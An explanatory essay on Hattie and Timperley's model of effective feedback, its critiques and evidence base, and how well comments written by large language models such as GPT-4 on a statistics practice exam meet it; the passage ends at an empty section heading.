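# Hattie and Timperley's model of effective feedback, and how well feedback from large language models meets it

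## Feedback in education and comments written by language models

Feedback, in education, is information about how well a learner has done or understood something. The best-known account of what makes it effective is *The Power of Feedback* (2007), by John Hattie and Helen Timperley of the University of Auckland. They argued that feedback should answer three questions for the learner (Where am I going? How am I going? Where to next?), and that its effect depends on which of four levels it addresses: the task, the process behind it, the learner's regulation of their own work, or the learner as a person. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) note in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* that this was by far the most cited of the 14 feedback models Lipnevich and Panadero compared in 2021, with more than 14,000 citations.

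Hattie and Timperley had feedback from teachers, classmates and books in mind. Large language models (LLMs) have since become another source. An LLM is an AI system that has learned from a very large body of text to write answers to written requests, called prompts. If the prompt contains an exam question and a student's answer, the LLM can write a comment on that answer in seconds, and some universities now use LLMs for this. Asking whether such comments do what good feedback does requires a few definitions.

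### What counts as feedback

Hattie and Timperley define feedback as information that an agent provides about aspects of someone's performance or understanding. The agent can be a teacher who corrects a mistake, a classmate who suggests another method, or a parent who offers encouragement. Learners also get feedback when they look up the answer at the back of the book. An LLM can also be an agent under this definition.

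The definition excludes first-time teaching, because feedback "happens second", after the learner has tried something. A remark that a student forgot one of the averages is feedback, while a lecture on averages is instruction. In practice the two can overlap, because a comment that corrects a mistake and then explains the whole topic again has become a small lesson. LLMs can explain at any length, so their comments easily become lessons. Hattie and Timperley also think feedback is the wrong tool for students who never understood the material at all. A comment can correct an idea that a student has misread, but these students need more teaching, and a comment may only feel threatening to them.

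A newer definition, in Winstone and Boud's *The need to disentangle assessment and feedback in higher education* (2021), treats feedback as a process in which learners make sense of information about their performance and use it to learn. This excludes a comment that nobody opens, whereas Hattie and Timperley's definition includes it, even though it may be useless, since they accept that learners can take up feedback, alter it or reject it. The older definition is more convenient for studying LLMs because it lets researchers check what a comment contains separately from what the student did with it.

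A grade judges finished work and has to be fair and defensible, whereas feedback is supposed to change the next piece of work. According to Winstone and Boud, the same marker usually does both in one sitting, and grading tends to take priority. The comment "You lost two marks because you did not name the mode" justifies a score but does little to help the student recognise a mode next week. One academic in their survey called such comments a "backside-covering exercise" against student complaints.

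In 1967 the philosopher Michael Scriven distinguished formative evaluation, which serves to improve a curriculum while it is being developed, from summative evaluation, which serves to decide whether the finished curriculum is worth adopting. Two years later Benjamin Bloom applied the distinction to classroom tests. Wiliam (2014), in *Formative assessment and contingency in the regulation of learning processes*, considers it a mistake to call tests themselves formative or summative, because the difference lies in how the evidence is used. A lecturer who reads a set of exam answers to decide who passes is using them summatively. If the same lecturer notices that half the class confuses two averages and reteaches the topic, the same answers have also served a formative purpose. Black and Wiliam (2009), in *Developing the theory of formative assessment*, define practice as formative to the extent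 that teachers, learners or their peers use evidence of achievement to choose next steps that are likely to be better, or better founded, than the ones they would have chosen without it.

The distinction already affects what universities let AI do. *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (Biranchi Poudyal, Internet Policy Review, November 2026) describes two Australian policies. The University of Sydney prohibits AI-driven marks in summative assessment but permits approved AI for formative assessment and feedback. The University of Melbourne lets staff use AI to help evaluate students' work if they review the output and remain responsible for the judgment.

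### Why individual comments are scarce

LLMs are attractive mostly because of the amount of feedback that large classes need. Jollet, in *How to provide feedback to large classes*, attributes the difficulty to lack of time and to marking and quality checks that do not scale with student numbers. *Implementing summative assessment with a formative flavour*, a case study from Australia, describes a first-year psychology course with 1,500 students in its largest semester, spread over several campuses and an online group, and about 25 markers on casual contracts. Each student completed three linked assignments, and a marker recorded about five minutes of spoken comments on each. That comes to about 375 hours of recordings in a semester, not counting the time markers spent watching the students' videos and reading their written work.

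Keeping the marking consistent took still more time. Markers differed in experience and worked far apart, so senior staff marked a sample of the assignments again, without seeing the first mark, and sent each marker comments on the feedback they had written. They repeated this until the marker reached the required standard. The course shows that a large class can have individual feedback on an ordinary budget. But the staff gave it on three assignments, which they graded anyway, and not on the practice questions where students might try things out.

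Even one practice exam can produce a large number of answers to comment on. Herklotz and colleagues studied an introductory statistics course with about 300 students at LMU Munich. Seventy of them took a practice exam of 38 tasks, and each of their 2,389 answers received a comment. At two minutes per comment, a human marker would have needed about 80 hours, for an exam that did not count toward the grade. Instructors in this position usually give feedback to the whole class instead, or have students assess each other.

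The realistic alternative to an LLM's comment is often no individual comment at all, so Herklotz and colleagues chose not to compare their LLM comments with human feedback. This is a fair argument for large courses, but showing that LLM comments are better than none would not show that they match a competent teacher's.

### What an LLM feedback system receives and returns

The Munich course used StudyLabs, a commercial platform that sends student work to an LLM and displays the reply. When the students sat the practice exam in January 2024, the LLM was OpenAI's GPT-4. For every task, the platform sent GPT-4 the task's wording, the instructor's correct solution, the scoring guidelines and the student's answer. Including the solution matters a good deal because the model can compare the student's answer with it and has less need to work out the statistics itself.

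The model received these materials along with a system prompt, a set of instructions that stayed the same for every student. StudyLabs' system prompt was generic and did not draw on research on feedback. Its instructions were to give clear, supportive and constructive answers in consistently positive, motivating language, match explanations to the student's level of understanding, and stay within the material provided. Studies use the word "prompt" to mean either these instructions alone or the instructions and materials together.

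The package did not include the lectures or any record of how the student had done in earlier weeks. These omissions matter because the model was supposed to adapt to the student's level, and its only evidence of that level was the student's answer and any earlier messages. In a multiple-choice task, the answer may be just two ticked boxes. For a later practice exam in the same course, Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues (2025) had to leave a task out of their sample in *Beyond Correctness* because they could not pass its graph to the LLM.

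The platform returned a score and a written comment. One task listed the mean, the median, the standard deviation and the mode, and asked students to pick out the measures of central tendency, which describe the middle of a set of data. Some students chose only the mean and the median. One of them received a comment that said the answer was almost right but incomplete, because the mean and the median were correct but the mode was missing. It added that the student had rightly left out the standard deviation, which measures spread, and ended with advice to check every option and a "good work". Because the score and comment arrived together, the entanglement that Winstone and Boud describe in human marking also occurs here, although the score in a practice exam has no consequences.

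A comment like this is a single message that can end the exchange. In other systems, the LLM acts as a tutor in a conversation, writing a question and then basing its next message on the student's reply. StudyLabs offered both, since students could chat further about any comment they had received. Black and Wiliam make a similar distinction for teachers, between adjustments during a discussion and later responses, such as comments on homework. A tutor in conversation can find out why the student missed the mode and hold back the answer while the student thinks, whereas the writer of a single comment has to guess the reason and has only one chance to address it.

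One-off comments and dialogues also call for different research. A one-off comment is a fixed text that someone can read and score. In a dialogue, the feedback is spread over many messages that each depend on what the student typed, and much of the conversation may be instruction rather than feedback. If students learn from an LLM tutor, that is evidence about the whole conversation and applies only loosely to written comments. Ippisch and colleagues note that most studies of LLMs in education have looked at a single interaction and only a few at dialogue.

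### How researchers measure whether feedback works

Suppose two groups of students take the same test, marked out of 100. The group that received comments averages 74 and the group that received none averages 70. Whether four points is a lot depends on how widely the scores vary. Researchers therefore calculate an effect size by dividing the difference by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If the standard deviation is 10 in both groups, the effect size is (74 − 70) / 10 = 0.4. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average student in the first group does better than about 66% of the second. If the standard deviation were 20, the effect size would be only 0.2.

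The usual symbol for this number is d. Many papers instead report g, which is d with a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate the effect. With 20 students in total, the 0.4 above would shrink to 0.38. A negative value means that the group with feedback did worse. Effect sizes put an essay mark and a statistics quiz on one scale, but they don't show what the comparison group received, and an effect of 0.4 over no feedback is a very different result from 0.4 over a teacher's feedback.

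A meta-analysis pools the effect sizes of many studies into one average, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies, which tend to be larger. If a study of 50 students has an effect of 0.6 and another of 150 students has an effect of 0.2, the plain average is 0.4, but weighting by the number of students lowers it to 0.3. Pooling makes the estimate more stable, but it can also combine studies that are too different to average. The spread of effects matters as much as the average, because an average of 0.3 may come from studies with effects all near 0.3 or from a mixture of large gains and harm.

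This arithmetic doesn't show that the feedback caused the difference. Students who choose to read their comments may be more diligent and would have scored higher anyway. Black and Wiliam chose not to require improved learning in their definition of formative practice, because nobody can observe what the same student would have learned without the feedback. A randomised trial solves this problem for groups, though not for individuals. Chance decides who receives the feedback, so each group has roughly the same number of diligent and careless students, and a difference too large to put down to luck suggests that the feedback caused it. Even then, the trial measures only the difference between the conditions it compares. If one group gets LLM comments and the other gets nothing, a gain could come from the content of the comments or merely from having a reason to look at the work again.

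Studies of what comments contain face a different problem, because they rely on people reading the comments and sorting them into categories, and readers disagree. Inter-rater agreement measures how far two readers, or coders, reach the same verdicts. The raw percentage can mislead. Say two coders check 100 comments for an explanation of the student's mistake. Each finds one in 90 of the comments, and they agree on 90 of the 100 verdicts. That looks excellent, but two coders who each said "yes" 90 times at random would already agree on about 82. The statistic kappa takes out this chance agreement:

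kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most for features that nearly all or almost no comments have. A high kappa means that the coders apply a category in the same way, but other evidence is needed to determine whether the category is related to learning.

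### Pleasant comments and useful ones

Hattie and Timperley warn against assuming that people benefit from feedback because they want it. People find feedback reassuring and like to have it even when it doesn't improve their performance. This mistake is easier to make with LLMs because, while a tired marker's two-word comment is obviously uninformative, an LLM can write grammatical, friendly, polished comments with almost no content.

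The student who missed the mode might instead have received the comment "Well done, you clearly have a solid grasp of central tendency! Next time, be sure to read every option carefully." Many students would be glad of this comment, but it does not mention the mode. A better one would name the missing measure, explain what it has in common with the other two, and suggest a way to check the next answer. But an LLM could also get the statistics wrong in the same confident tone, or give an explanation too advanced for a first-year student. The student might also read only the score, or learn to tick one more box on this question and still not recognise a mode in new data.

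Judging whether an LLM's comment helps a student involves several questions: what information the comment contains, whether that information is correct and suits the student, whether the student acts on it, and whether the student later does better on a new task without a comment. Asking people whether a comment seems helpful does not separate these questions, and Ippisch and colleagues object that most earlier work judged LLM feedback by vague criteria of that kind. Hattie and Timperley's model gives researchers more definite criteria, at least for what information a comment contains.

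## The model: three questions and four levels

Hattie and Timperley start from the assessment researcher Royce Sadler's idea that feedback works by reducing the gap between what learners understand or can do now and what they are aiming for. The rest of the model describes which information reduces that gap, and under what conditions.

For example, a student has five waiting times at a bus stop (2, 3, 3, 4 and 18 minutes) and has to choose the value that best describes a typical wait. The mean is 30 / 5 = 6. The median, the middle value once the numbers are in order, is 3. The student chooses the mean "because it uses every number". The mean does use every number, including the 18, so the "typical" wait comes out longer than four of the five real ones. This student can calculate and knows that a choice needs a reason. The gap is that the student hasn't seen how one extreme value affects a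 mean.

### Closing the gap, or getting rid of it

Students can close a gap by trying harder, by which Hattie and Timperley mean putting effort into harder tasks or better work. Calculating the mean of another twenty data sets wouldn't help. Students can also look for a better strategy or for information they lack. If they know enough about the task to check their own work, they can learn to spot their errors and so give themselves feedback.

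But students can also remove the gap by changing or abandoning the goal. Some abandon it ("I'm just not a maths person"), and they often stop pursuing later goals too. Others blur it by combining it with so many other goals that they are bound to have met some, such as getting the arithmetic right, answering in a full sentence or handing the work in on time. Others lower it and settle for being able to calculate a mean. Hattie and Timperley add that when feedback doesn't help students close the gap, they may overstate how much they already understand, or explain the result in a way that makes effort seem pointless, for example by deciding that it was a trick question.

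Some ineffective feedback can look successful. For example, a student who has settled for getting the arithmetic right may be happy with a comment that praises it.

Teachers can make evasion harder by setting challenging, specific goals. "Choose the value that best describes a typical wait, and explain what the 18 does to each candidate" gives a marker much more to comment on than "understand averages". Teachers also have to win students' commitment to the goal, and Hattie and Timperley think teachers too often take that commitment for granted. In one experiment they cite, participants watched a film of either a high-performing or a low-performing student doing a class-scheduling task. Those who saw the high performer were then more committed to difficult goals of their own.

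### Three questions

Hattie and Timperley call the answer to "Where am I going?" "feed up". It covers the goal and the success criteria, which are used to judge whether the student has reached it. Comments often don't address the goal. In their example, pupils who are supposed to create a mood in a story get comments on spelling, presentation and length. A comment on decimal places would miss the bus-stop student's goal in the same way.

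Feedback that answers "How am I going?" (feed back) compares the work with a standard or the student's earlier work, or describes how well the student did on one part of the task. An example is "You worked out the mean correctly and gave a reason for choosing it, but the reason doesn't take the 18 into account."

The answer to "Where to next?" (feed forward) is too often "more": more tasks, more information, more expectations. Hattie and Timperley prefer a harder challenge, a better strategy, or more student control over the work. A good next step for this student might be to think of a question about the same five waits for which the mean would be the better choice. One example is how much time the five people lost altogether, since five times the mean gives the correct total of 30 minutes, while five times the median gives only 15.

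The questions depend on each other, since nobody can judge progress without some idea of the goal, but they don't have to come in order. Hattie and Timperley say that the boundaries between the questions are fuzzy and that learners often discover the goal while working. Students sometimes answer the third question with "wherever the teacher tells me to go", which Hattie and Timperley read as a sign of weak self-regulation or an overly controlling classroom.

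They also say that feed forward can have some of the most powerful effects on learning, but they cite no study there. *Feedback That Leads to Improvement in Student Essays*, a later paper by Hattie, Crivelli and colleagues, provides some support. It examined 3,204 school and university students who submitted an essay, received comments and then submitted a revised version. Comments about where to go next were associated with the largest gains. The study did not assign comments at random, so teachers who wrote this kind of comment may have differed in other ways, and it measured improvement in the same essay, not a new one. Four of the five authors worked for Turnitin, whose software collected the comments.

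Feed forward also seems fairly rare. Hattie and colleagues describe a study by Brooks and others, who recorded 12 hours of lessons in Queensland primary schools. Only 19% of the words of feedback were about where to go next, while 50% were about how the pupils were doing and 31% were about the goal.

### Four levels

The four levels concern what the answers to these questions are about.

At the task level, the student finds out how well they did the task. A comment might be: "6 is not the best description of a typical wait. Four of the five people waited 4 minutes or less, so the median, 3, fits better." The student can then replace a wrong idea with a better one, and Hattie and Timperley regard correct information as the base for everything else. But the benefit often doesn't carry over to other tasks. They cite a study in which students improved only on the questions that had received feedback.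 The bus-stop student might conclude that the median is always better and then use it to work out the total time lost.

Too much detail at this level can also do harm. Hattie and Timperley describe a study in which students had to rotate a "turtle" in a LOGO programming simulation. When the feedback on each attempt was immediate and very specific, the students couldn't develop an estimate of the rotation. With less of this feedback, they turned to strategies that took in more of the problem. In another experiment, students answered multiple-choice questions about a text. Those who saw only the correct answer did better afterwards than those who also got explanations of why the other options were wrong. The experimenters guessed that the explanations had made the errors more memorable, or that students had only skimmed them. Confident readers coped with feedback of any length. The possible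 harm from extra detail is a concern for feedback from LLMs, which can easily explain every wrong option.

Process-level feedback is about the strategies and relationships behind the task. An example is "Leave out the 18 and work out the mean and the median again. Which one changes, and why?" The mean drops from 6 to 3, while the median stays at 3. If the longest wait were 180 minutes instead of 18, the mean would be 38.4 and the median still 3. The student can now test other data sets the same way. According to Hattie and Timperley, a cue like this helps because it lets students reject a mistaken idea and shows them where to look next, and they cite evidence that process-level feedback does more for deep learning than task-level feedback. It can still fail, because students who discover an error estimate whether more effort is likely to help, and some decide that it isn't. Task-level feedback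 is useful again at this point, because knowing what they got right can give students the confidence to try a new strategy.

Self-regulation is how learners check, direct and correct their own work. A comment at this level leaves the choice of method to the student: "Before you settle on a typical value, how could you check it against the data yourself?" The hope is that the student will later ask this unprompted. Hattie and Timperley say that effective learners give themselves this kind of feedback while they work, whereas weaker ones depend on a teacher or on the task itself. So the students who most need to improve their self-regulation may be the least able to act on the comment, for example because they don't know what "typical" means.

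Self-regulation also covers whether students seek feedback. Asking takes effort and can be embarrassing, and students may misread the reply. Hattie and Timperley distinguish students who ask for hints from those who ask for the answer, and firmly connect only asking for hints with self-regulation. They also want students to be able to tell what caused a result. Poor marks without clear reasons can damage students' confidence, and undeserved success can leave them unsure what they did right, so that they begin to prepare excuses for failing.

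Feedback at the self level is about the learner as a person, such as "Great effort! You're a natural at statistics." Hattie and Timperley include this level because it is common in classrooms, not because it works. They object to praise mainly because it contains so little information. A student who reads this comment learns nothing about the goal, their progress toward it or the next step. Praise can help only indirectly, if it changes how hard students try, how engaged they are or how capable they feel. It can also backfire, because students who are thinking about how they look to others may avoid difficult tasks for fear of failing.

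Hattie and Timperley accept that students like praise. In one sample of adolescents, 64% wanted it quietly and in private, 26% wanted it loudly and in public, and 10% preferred the teacher to say nothing. But in a series of experiments, older students took praise after a success as a sign that the teacher thought they had little ability, and criticism after a failure as a sign that the teacher thought they were able but lazy. Younger children took both at face value. Hattie and Timperley make an exception for praise tied to something the student did, such as "You gave a reason for your choice, so we can test it", because it contains some information about the work.

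In their diagram, each of the three questions works at each of the four levels, which makes twelve combinations. Nine of them are easy to fill in for the bus-stop student:

| Level | Where am I going? | How am I going? | Where to next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the value that best describes a typical wait | 6 is higher than four of the five waits | Compare 6 with the median |
| Process | Understand how an extreme value affects each measure | Your reason leaves out what the 18 does to the mean | Work out both measures again without the 18 |
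| Self-regulation | Be able to judge your own choice of measure | You gave a reason but didn't check it against the data | Decide on a check to make before you answer |

A fourth row, for the self level, is hard to write because, as Hattie and Timperley write, praise rarely addresses any of the three questions. This is slightly inconsistent with their diagram, which pairs the self level with all three.

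### Why a misconception is easier to correct than a blank

Suppose a second student also answers 6, but only because "mean" was the one word in the question they recognised. The comment "Leave out the 18 and work out both again" would probably help the first student, who has an idea to revise. The second student has nothing to connect it to, so Hattie and Timperley would give them more teaching instead.

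They support this with research on confidence. Learners who were sure of a wrong answer study the feedback for longer, because they want to know what happened, while those who were guessing largely ignore it. The theory comes from Raymond Kulhavy and William Stock, and it has not held up very well. Lipnevich and Panadero report in *A Review of Feedback Models and Theories* that a 1994 replication attempt did find differences in how long students studied their feedback, but fitting the feedback to students' confidence had no significant effect on what they learned. Reteaching students who are completely lost still seems sensible to me on other grounds, but there is little evidence for a finer rule based on confidence.

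The two bus-stop students differ only in their reasons, so a marker who sees nothing but the answer "6" can't tell them apart.

### Timing, and positive or negative feedback

Hattie and Timperley hoped that the levels would settle some old arguments, such as whether feedback should be immediate or delayed. They suggest that immediate correction helps students learn a task faster at first but hinders them when they are trying to become fluent.

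Hattie and Timperley cite conflicting studies on the timing of feedback. They first report a meta-analysis by Kulik and Kulik in which some delay helped at the task level (an effect size of 0.36) and immediate feedback helped at the process level (0.28). In the next paragraph they argue the reverse, that immediate feedback is likely to be better for tasks and delayed feedback for processes. They base this on a study by Clariana and colleagues, in which delay made no real difference on easy test items (−0.06) but a very large one on difficult items (1.17). The conflict arises partly because neither study seems to have measured levels. Hattie and Timperley treated tests as task level and classroom activities as process level in the first study, and difficult items as process level in the second.

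*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) describes the 2007 results on timing as inconsistent. *A review of feedback models and typologies* (Panadero and Lipnevich, 2021) cites newer work that found no difference between immediate and delayed feedback, with some signs that delay suits complex tasks. It adds that timing also depends on the subject, since music students, for example, expect immediate feedback. So the model gives no general reason to prefer an LLM's comments just because it can write them in seconds.

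Hattie and Timperley argue that whether feedback should be positive or negative also depends on its level. At the task level both can work, but "No, not the mean" is of little use unless the student also learns why that answer is wrong. At the self-regulation level, the better choice depends largely on whether students care about the goal. They cite experiments in which positive feedback motivated people more than negative feedback for things they wanted to do, and less for things they had to do. They suspect that the advantage of negative feedback for things people had to do is short-lived, because people driven by criticism may avoid such tasks later.

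The effects of positive and negative feedback also depend on students' belief in their own ability. Confident students may seek out criticism to improve. Less confident students may lose motivation after criticism, and may even avoid the next task after a success because another attempt could spoil it. Hattie and Timperley say negative feedback is more powerful at the self level, but the research they describe there is mostly about how people protect their view of themselves, not how much they learn. Wisniewski and colleagues also consider these results inconsistent. These findings give little support to an instruction to be positive with every student, such as the one in StudyLabs' system prompt.

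### Where the levels run together

The 2007 paper does not always make clear where one level ends and the next begins, which makes it harder to sort comments into levels. Hattie and Timperley treat strategies for detecting errors as a major type of process-level feedback, but they also list monitoring and correcting one's own mistakes under self-regulation. Wisniewski and colleagues distinguish the two more clearly, defining process-level feedback as feedback about choosing or developing a strategy and self-regulation feedback as feedback about monitoring how one uses it.

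This is enough to classify the two comments above, but not every comment. "Before you answer, see whether your value is close to most of the data" gives the student a strategy, but the strategy is a check, so two careful coders could disagree about its level. Smit, in *How to optimise the use of Hattie and Timperley’s feedback levels*, gives two examples from primary mathematics that are almost as hard to tell apart. "What step is needed next in the reasoning process?" is process level, whereas "Have you checked all the steps needed for the argumentation?" is self-regulation. The difference is whether the pupil has to find a step or check the steps.

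The self level has a similar problem. Hattie and Timperley give "Great effort" as an example of it, but a page later they say that praise directed at effort is more useful than praise of the person. Presumably, to be more useful, the comment would have to mention what the effort went into. Another of their examples, "That's an intelligent response, well done", appears to be about the response rather than the student.

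Panadero and Lipnevich raise this last point as part of a broader criticism. They sort the purposes of feedback into three groups: learning and performance, motivation and emotion, and self-regulated learning. They merge the task and process levels, because both concern the content of the work and the thinking it requires, and fold the self level into the other groups. For example, "You are a great student" might motivate someone or help them come to see themselves as a good student. They cite research finding that praise is neither harmful nor motivating in itself.

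The two sides disagree less about praise than they seem to. Hattie and Timperley also accept that praise can work through effort and confidence, but they object that it usually doesn't. I am less convinced by merging the task and process levels. "The median is 3" and "see what happens without the 18" are both about content, but only the second gives the student something to use on the next data set. Researchers can't use a scheme that combines them to find out whether the difference affects learning. Panadero and Lipnevich themselves say that the right number of categories depends on what a researcher wants to do with them.

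Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the levels describe both what a comment contains and what it is for. The question "How could you check it yourself?" is about self-regulation and is meant to make the student better at checking. But if the student uses it only to correct this one answer, it has worked as task-level feedback. A coder who has only the text can judge what the comment is about, and perhaps guess its purpose, but can't see its effect. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring only the content, as long as they don't treat the score as a measure of self-regulation.

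### Is the order a finding?

Hattie and Timperley write that feedback is most effective when it moves students from the task to the process and then to self-regulation. Teachers' guides such as The Education Hub's *What is feedback?* repeat this as established fact, but the sentence has no citation in the 2007 paper. The paper's conclusion makes the weaker claim that feedback "ideally" moves through the levels, typically as students become more fluent. This is a plausible description of how people improve, but it isn't evidence that the same comments would work less well in a different order. Testing that would take an experiment that varied the order.

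Wisniewski and colleagues (2020) pooled 435 studies in a meta-analysis, but none of their results isolates a level or tests the order of the levels. They sorted feedback into reinforcement or punishment, corrective feedback, and "high-information" feedback. The last group mixes the task and process levels and sometimes self-regulation. Mead (2023) considers this a weakness, and notes that it is also unclear how much process-level feedback went into the corrective group. Wisniewski and colleagues also wanted to code the three questions, but dropped them because the studies, or at least their abstracts, gave too little information.

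Smit suggests an alternative to the fixed sequence, in which teachers should choose the level that fits the problem a student has at that moment. He also describes a proposal by Brooks and colleagues that is close to the original, in which novices need feedback on the task and proficient learners benefit more from the other two levels. Smit and his co-authors studied 44 teachers and 804 pupils in the fifth and sixth grades, and found that task-level feedback predicted pupils' achievement in mathematical reasoning through their interest in mathematics. This correlation doesn't show that task-level feedback caused the achievement, but it is some evidence against the idea that this level is only a first step.

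I think the bus-stop example favours Smit. The student has already calculated the mean correctly, so the process comment is the obvious place to start. A much stronger student who had added up the numbers wrongly would only need to hear that the total is 30.

### More levels are not necessarily better

By Hattie and Timperley's account, a comment that covers all four levels could be worse than one that covers three. They write that "simply providing more feedback is not the answer", and that adding praise of the person to task-level feedback makes it weaker.

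Even the three useful levels can interfere with one another. If the bus-stop student first reads that the median fits better, they already know what recalculating without the 18 will show. If the next sentence asks how they could have checked the answer themselves, they have nothing left to check. A tutor could spread these points over several turns of a conversation, but a single comment has to give them all at once. Hattie and Timperley do think that task-level and process-level feedback can strengthen each other, so combining levels may still be worthwhile. But a scoring scheme that gives a point for every level present rewards the combination whether or not it helps the student.

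### The model's standing

The model is clearly popular. For their review, Lipnevich and Panadero collected 67 models from their own libraries, two earlier reviews and the replies of 27 experts. Every expert named Hattie and Timperley's. Hattie was one of the experts, as were the creators of several other models, but that hardly explains a unanimous result. Hattie and Timperley's model was also the most cited in the review, with about twice as many citations as the second, a 1996 model by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi.

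Panadero and Lipnevich think the model has done so well because it is simple, makes intuitive sense and rests on solid evidence. They consider it more specific than general philosophies of feedback but less restrictive than a set of detailed rules. Lipnevich and Panadero put it among the models that grew out of meta-analyses, and mention later studies in which researchers sorted feedback from teachers, classmates and students themselves into its levels. These studies show that the categories are usable, but not that the levels affect learning as the model predicts. The two reviewers ask their colleagues to test existing models instead of inventing more.

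The comparison also shows what the model leaves out. Panadero and Lipnevich sorted the 14 models by theme, and they list Hattie and Timperley's under the description of feedback and under teaching, but not among the models that explain how students process feedback, how the people involved interact, or how students' individual characteristics change the effect. Hattie and Timperley's paper does discuss confidence, self-belief and the reasons students avoid asking for help at length. But none of this is in the diagram, so a researcher who scores comments by the three questions and four levels will miss it.

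Hattie has come to a similar view. In 2019 he told Lipnevich and Panadero that the big idea missing from the 2007 paper was to think of feedback "more in terms of what is received as opposed to what is given". In 2023 he and Mandouit revised the model from the learner's perspective.

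## Which kinds of feedback have improved learning

Hattie and Timperley argue that feedback matters a great deal. They report that its average effect size is 0.79, about twice the typical effect of schooling. They take that typical effect, 0.40, from Hattie's 1999 comparison of more than 100 influences on achievement. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.79 means that the average student with feedback would do better than about 79% of students without it. A few influences, such as direct instruction (0.93), ranked higher, while homework (0.41) and smaller classes (0.12) ranked far lower.

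This evidence predates LLM comments and covers feedback from teachers, classmates, tests and simpler software. It can suggest what a good comment should contain, but it doesn't show whether comments from an LLM improve learning. Later meta-analyses of AI feedback address that question.

### Where the 0.79 comes from

The results printed in the 2007 paper don't average 0.79. The table of feedback studies has a title that promises 12 meta-analyses, but it contains 13 rows, from 1.24 for feedback to students in special education down to 0.12 for teachers' praise:

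1.24 + 1.13 + 0.81 + 0.74 + 0.60 + 0.52 + 0.38 + 0.34 + 0.29 + 0.28 + 0.28 + 0.14 + 0.12 = 6.87

6.87 / 13 = 0.53

An unweighted average is the right check because Hattie's syntheses, as Wisniewski and colleagues explain, gave every meta-analysis the same weight, however many studies it contained. Weighting the rows by their number of effects gives an average of about 0.45, which widens the gap.

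Five of the rows arguably don't belong in the table. One compares immediate with delayed feedback, so it doesn't measure the effect of feedback compared with none. The other four concern rewards, rewards and punishments, praise, and feedback from student ratings. The eight remaining rows average 0.67, which is still too low.

According to the text, the meta-analyses contain 6,972 effects, but the table rows that give a number add up to only 911. The 0.79 therefore probably comes from a larger collection than the table shows, perhaps Hattie's 1999 database. A second table in the paper sorts 13,370 effects from that database by type of feedback, and their weighted average is 0.56. Without the 4,410 effects for praise, the average rises to 0.77. This is close to 0.79, but Hattie and Timperley don't say that they left praise out, and they don't show how they calculated their figure.

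Critics have found other arithmetical problems in Hattie's work. His 2008 book, *Visible Learning*, ranked influences on achievement by effect size. The education commentator Stephen Downes relays a complaint that one of the book's statistics is supposed to be a probability but ranges from −49% to 219%.

An average of 0.53 would still put feedback above the 0.40 benchmark, but it would no longer be twice the typical effect. Feedback would also rank below students' prior ability (0.71), which it exceeds at 0.79. Because the derivation is missing, 0.79 is not a reliable estimate of the gain to expect from a feedback system.

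### Why feedback sometimes makes performance worse

Hattie and Timperley (2007) describe *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) as the most systematic of the 13 meta-analyses. It included only studies that had a control group and at least ten participants, measured performance, and didn't mix the feedback with another change. Hattie and Timperley report that its 131 studies had 12,652 participants and produced 470 effects, with an average size of 0.38. Many of the studies took place outside classrooms.

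Of the 470 effects, 32% were negative. If the effects followed a bell curve, a mean of 0.38 with 32% below zero would imply a standard deviation of about 0.8, twice the mean. About a fifth of the effects would then be larger than 1. Some of the negative results must be due to chance, since a small study can find a negative effect even when the feedback helped a little. But chance is unlikely to explain why nearly a third of the effects were negative, and Kluger and DeNisi built a theory around the harm feedback can do.

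In Kluger and DeNisi's theory, feedback can shift people's attention to the details of the task, to how hard they are trying, or to larger concerns such as what the result means for them as a person. Kluger and DeNisi concluded that feedback becomes less effective as attention moves away from the task and toward the self. For example, a student who reads "this is below the standard expected of you" may think about what the comment implies about them instead of how to improve the work.

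They tested the theory by comparing groups of studies. The table shows the contrasts most relevant to written comments, with the number of effects in brackets.

| Feature of the feedback or task | Average effect with it | Average effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the change since earlier attempts | 0.55 (50) | 0.28 (380) |
| Comes from a computer | 0.41 (87) | 0.23 (337) |
| Praises performance on the task | 0.09 (80) | 0.34 (358) |
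| Threatens self-esteem (much or little) | 0.08 (102) | 0.47 (170) |
| Task is very complex (or not complex) | 0.03 (107) | 0.55 (114) |
| Is meant to discourage | −0.14 (49) | 0.33 (388) |

These are comparisons between different studies, so the features may not have caused the differences. Experimenters who used praise may also have chosen easier tasks or younger participants. In the praise row, 0.34 is the average effect of feedback that contained no praise, so giving no feedback would not have produced it. Hattie and Timperley come close to misreading this figure when they write that "no praise" has a greater impact.

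The average effect of feedback on complex tasks is practically zero, which is the most worrying result for anyone who comments on essays or proofs. Feedback on difficult work may need to be much better than it was in these studies, or one round may be too little. Kluger and DeNisi describe the role of task characteristics as "still poorly understood".

The advantage for computers fits their theory, since people have less reason to wonder what somebody thinks of them when a machine reports their score. But computers before 1996 could do little more than report results, and an LLM that greets students warmly and praises their effort gives some of the social signals that those programs lacked. The contrast for earlier attempts suggests a useful kind of comment ("last time you left out the units, and this time they are all there"), but a system can write it only if it has a record of the student's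 earlier work, which the StudyLabs prompt did not include.

### Marks and praise next to a comment

In 1958, Ellis Page compared short written comments with grades alone in 74 classrooms, and the students who received comments did better on later tests. Hattie and Timperley report that in Ruth Butler's 1988 study, students who received only comments made learning gains, while those who received only marks, or comments with either marks or praise, did not.

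Many feedback systems, including StudyLabs, return a score and a comment together. If Butler's result holds for them, the score may cancel out the benefit of the comment. But the result comes from a single study, and a score on a voluntary practice exam may matter less to students than a mark from their teacher. Still, showing the comment first and the score later would be easy to test.

Hattie and Timperley read the result as evidence that feedback about the self weakens feedback about the task. That doesn't quite follow from their own definitions, because a mark is information about how well a student did the task. Kluger and DeNisi's account fits better, because it explains how a mark can still turn a student's attention to how they compare with others.

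The tone of feedback may matter in a similar way. Hattie and Timperley cite a meta-analysis by Edward Deci and colleagues, in which tangible rewards reduced people's interest in tasks they had found interesting (an effect size of −0.68). The reduction was larger (−0.78) when feedback sounded controlling, for example when it told students that they had performed as they "should". Deci and colleagues measured motivation, so the result doesn't show that these students learned less.

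### Does more information help more?

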